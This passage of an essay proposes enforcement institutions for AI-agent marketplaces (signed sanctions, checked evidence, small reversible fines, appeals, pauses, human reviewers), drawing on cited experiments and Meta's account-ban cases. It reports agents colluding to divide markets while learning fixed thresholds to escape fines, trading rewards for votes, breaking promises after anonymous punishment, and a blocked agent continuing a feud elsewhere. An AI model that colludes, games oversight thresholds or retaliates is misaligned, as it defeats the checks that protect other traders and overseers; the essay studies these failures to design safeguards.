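| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Software classified these messages, and nobody checked the classifications against human judgment. It seems to have counted some harmless offers, such as Qwen's proposal that two agents each contribute 10 tokens. Still, an enforcer that trades rewards for votes has a reason to be lenient with its supporters.

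Somebody has to pay for enforcement, so no enforcer is completely free of interests. A flat fee from all traders gives it less reason to punish than a share of the fines would, much as a flat fee worked better for the Liberian leaders. But even with a flat fee, the marketplace still earns more from some sellers than from others.

### A known enforcer and a responsible owner

An enforcer's identity has to be verifiable so that targets know a sanction is official and don't blame a rival for it. When Seyedin and colleagues took tokens from agents without telling them who had punished them or why, three models that had never broken a promise about their contributions began to do so. Claude broke 2 per cent of these promises, GPT-4o 2.4 per cent and Grok 4.3 per cent. These are small changes from a few runs, and the agents could have guessed that only the manager could punish, so the results give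 only slight support for signing every sanction and giving a reason.

A sanction can be signed without revealing who complained. The marketplace can know who filed a report, and hold that person's company responsible if the report is false, without telling the target who filed it.

The agents on both sides also need identifiable owners. Otherwise, a company can escape a poor reliability score by replacing the agent with a fresh copy, and victims may have nobody to complain to, as happened to MJ Rathbun's victim. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms, already has a similar requirement for human traders. Under Article 30, in the text published by the Council of the EU, a marketplace must suspend traders who fail to correct or complete their identity information. It must keep that information for six months after the relationship ends, and may pass it to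 third parties only where the law requires. Sanctions against an AI agent could likewise apply to the company behind it, though a company could evade them by registering other companies.

Enforcement also needs to be a specific agent's job. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues had one manager agent and eight coding agents build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95 per cent of cases and keep costs low, but no program could do both. A team of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent running the same model, though with two other Claude models the gap was 5 points or less.

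The team's agents tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix harm they found. The researchers tried several remedies and estimated the gain over the ordinary team across five Claude models.

| Remedy | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 |
| One agent named as safety lead, free to change any file | 26.4 |
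| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 |

Telling every agent that it was responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work or refer concerns to the manager. A marketplace that leaves enforcement to whichever agent notices a violation may have the same problem. The tested agents all shared a goal, though, and none resisted the safety lead, whose job was to fix files, not punish anyone.

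### Evidence that somebody has checked

Checking accusations protects innocent agents from being punished on another agent's word alone. Ye and Steinhardt's markets showed how much harm unchecked reports can do. The enforcing program in *Institutional AI* used no reports. It opened a case only when public market figures crossed fixed thresholds, and it recorded the evidence in a log that nobody could later edit.

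Fixed thresholds are easy to apply, but firms can learn them. The program granted a fined firm relief only while a standard measure of market concentration was at or below 0.65. With two firms, that allows one to hold up to 77 per cent of a product's sales. In the market above, ordinary competition would give the cheaper producer about 64 per cent. Firms could therefore divide much of the market and still qualify for relief. A fixed threshold could also deny relief to a firm that specialized on its own, because the figures alone don't show whether it agreed to specialize.

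A marketplace can also look for violations itself. Article 31 of the DSA requires marketplaces to make reasonable efforts to check at random whether official databases list the products on sale as illegal. Random checks don't depend on which rivals complain, so they could uncover offences that an agent's allies overlook.

### Small first sanctions that can be reversed

A small first sanction limits the harm of a mistake and gives the target less reason to retaliate. *Institutional AI* used warnings, then fines of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of a round's profit, then suspension. Across the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. Two rounds of improvement earned a firm a credit that lowered its fine by one level, so a punished firm could benefit by improving instead of resisting.

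Small fines deter only if offenders expect to receive them. Dividing the market was worth about 356 a round to each firm, so it becomes unprofitable when the chance of being fined times the size of the fine exceeds that gain.

| Fine, as share of a profit of 1,800 | Amount | Chance of a fine needed to remove the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 630 | 56% |
| 75% | 1,350 | 26% |
| 100% | 1,800 | 20% |

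A mild enforcer therefore has to catch violations more often than a harsh one. It also has to recognize repeat offenders, since a company that splits its cheating among ten accounts could collect ten warnings. No version of the experiment began with heavy penalties, so the results don't show that starting small worked better. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) makes a theoretical case for applying Ostrom's principles to organizations that use AI agents, but doesn't test them.

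A published scale of penalties also works as a promise. An agent that knows a first offence will bring at most a warning has less reason to attack first. A 2025 report on multi-agent risks by Lewis Hammond and colleagues lists commitment problems among the causes of coordination failure, conflict and collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest published scales of escalation as a remedy.

Some sanctions are easier to undo than others. An enforcer can refund a fine and restore a limit, but it can't bring back customers who left during a suspension. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes incident-reporting systems and rollbacks, which are tools that would void or reverse an agent's actions.

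### An appeal that replaces revenge

An appeal gives a wrongly punished agent, or its company, a way to recover its loss without hurting the enforcer. It must have a real chance of success, or revenge will look more useful.

The DSA sets a standard for correcting wrong decisions. Article 20, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires platforms to reverse them without undue delay and to give reasons when they decide a complaint. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". Article 30 extends the right to complain to traders whom a marketplace suspends over identity information. An AI agent has no right to complain, but the company running it probably would.

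Meta's account bans show that an appeals process can exist without working. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, citing fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and ruled out further review. In another case, hackers seized the accounts of the group JuneteenthNY, and Meta then deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. The group's organizer sent identity documents and complained to a US regulator, but made no progress until the *New York Times* intervened.

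Meta says that its new moderation tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff, and that older tools banned the five accounts the newspaper raised. If so, the new tools would wrongly ban 87 people for every 100 wrongly banned by staff, and those 87 would still need someone to hear their appeals. If the same system also hears the appeals, it may simply repeat its mistakes. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals, but neither the petition nor the press reports show what share of appeals are decided wrongly.

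The European Commission has since made Meta promise a better procedure. Its *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* gives the company four months from 30 November 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), users who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files.

Meta's new procedure may not be enough. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, reports that the organization Repro Uncensored has documented more than 700 cases across Europe this year, and that account holders describe their efforts to use the DSA as largely unsuccessful. The organization's founder wants Meta to explain who will examine the new evidence, and wants the Commission to press Meta to set clear deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. The new procedure also cuts the number of clicks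 needed to report content from between 11 and 20 to two, which will make honest reports easier but could also make false ones easier.

### A pause, and a person who can stop the process

A pause would take effect when two parties keep sanctioning or reporting each other. In the earlier illustration of a feud, where each sanction provoked 1.2 times as much damage on average, pausing the exchange after one reply would limit the total damage from a 30-point fine to 66 points instead of several hundred. At the reply rates found among people, a pause would prevent very little damage, so it would mainly protect against the rare dispute that keeps escalating.

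Nobody seems to have tested such a pause on language-model agents. The closest example is in *Institutional AI*, where the program rejected 244 requests to suspend a firm because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough.

A pause can help whoever struck first, and a cheat could provoke a quarrel to delay a complaint against it. The marketplace should therefore hold new reports and examine them later. Even then, the parties can continue the quarrel elsewhere, as the agent that Wikipedia's editors blocked did on its blog.

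Someone must also have the authority to end the exchange. People stopped Wikipedia's bot fights quickly once they knew about them, but whether people could keep up with a busy marketplace depends on how many cases reach them. If an enforcer imposes 10,000 sanctions a day, companies contest 2 per cent, and each case takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 50 hours, about a day's work for six people. If software contests every sanction because appealing is free, the marketplace needs more than 300 reviewers. Charging a fee and refunding it when an appeal succeeds would discourage that, though small businesses might not risk the money.

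### One mistaken sanction, followed through

Suppose agents A and B shop for the customers of two rival companies, and each earns its company $1,000 a day. The marketplace forbids reserving goods without intending to buy them. One morning, a payment fault cancels 40 of A's purchases, and the reservations lapse. B, which wanted the same goods, reports A for hoarding. B honestly believes that A broke the rule, but nobody did.

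Without any of the parts of backing, the marketplace's enforcer acts on the report and suspends A for a week without giving a reason, which costs A's company $7,000. The company guesses that B complained, because B was the only rival for those goods, and tells its second agent, C, to report every reservation that B lets lapse. Every agent lets a few lapse, so the enforcer suspends B for a week too. B's company then has another agent report C, which also earns $1,000 a day, and the enforcer suspends C for a week. One payment fault has now cost the two companies $21,000, and they can keep reporting each other's agents for as long as they have agents left.

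With the parts in place, the enforcer may still make the same mistake.

| What happens | Part that makes the difference |
|---|---|
| The enforcer checks the reservation log but not the payment records, and wrongly finds that A hoarded | Checked evidence, which fails here |
| It halves A's reservation limit for one day, which costs A's company $500 if it runs the full day | Small first sanction |
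| It signs the notice and gives the rule, the evidence and the way to appeal, but not B's name | Mandate and identity |
| A's company appeals and attaches the payment records | Appeal |
| C reports B, and the marketplace holds the report because their companies are already in a dispute | Pause |
| After six hours, an employee who had no part in the decision reverses it and clears A's record | Responsible person |
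| The enforcer examines C's report, finds a normal number of lapses and takes no action | Checked evidence |

A's company loses $125, which the marketplace can refund. Most of the saving comes from the small sanction and the quick appeal, and either one limits the loss if the other fails. If the appeal had no effect, the loss would be $500. If the enforcer had suspended A for a week but the employee had reversed it after six hours, the loss would be $250. With a week's suspension and an appeal that had no effect, A's company would again lose $7,000 and would have a strong reason to retaliate.

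The gentler system works less well when A is guilty. An agent that makes $800 by hoarding still gains $300 after paying a $500 penalty for a first offence, so later penalties have to rise quickly.

### Objections to a central enforcer

A central enforcer concentrates power, and elections may not check it. In the games by Seyedin and colleagues, single-model groups never replaced their manager in 27 elections. Mixed groups did so in 4 of 48, with Claude and Grok replacing each other. Challengers split the opposing votes, so incumbents won without a majority. A runoff or term limits might help. Appeals to an outside body would help more, because they don't require a majority to side with one wronged agent. The DSA provides for out-of-court dispute settlement. Meta's Oversight Board already reviews the company's decisions, and MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*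 (2026) reports that the board saw "due process concerns" in how Meta deactivates accounts. The board raised those concerns in June, and Hanson's case was still in the news in July.

The largest operator might also capture the enforcer. If agents vote, a company can gain votes by running more of them, so votes should belong to verified owners. Financial influence is harder to deal with. A marketplace that earns $200,000 a month from one company will be reluctant to drive it away over a few deceptive adverts. A public log would let outsiders compare how the enforcer treats large and small companies, but it wouldn't record the offences that the enforcer chose to ignore. An outside auditor would need to run random checks to find those.

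Safeguards also slow enforcement. In *Institutional AI*, the first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average. With the profits in the example, each firm could have gained nearly 1,800 by then. Some frauds can empty customers' accounts in minutes, before an appeal could be heard, so the enforcer could block the suspicious transactions at once and leave any penalty for later. But a temporary block can be as damaging as a ban for a company that sells through a single account, so the marketplace would have to limit how long a block lasts without a human decision.

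The hardest case is agents that recognize no common authority. All these parts assume a marketplace that can admit, fine and remove traders, but agents that deal with each other directly over the internet may have no such host. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* discusses commitment devices such as smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Two agents could each deposit $500 with such a program before trading and name an arbiter who can award one agent's deposit to the other. The arbiter could then penalize either agent without needing its cooperation. The paper leaves open whether private companies will provide enough of these tools and when the law should enforce agents' commitments. An agent that refuses to put up a deposit may still find others willing to trade with it, and anyone it cheats can only refuse to deal with it again, warn others or strike back.
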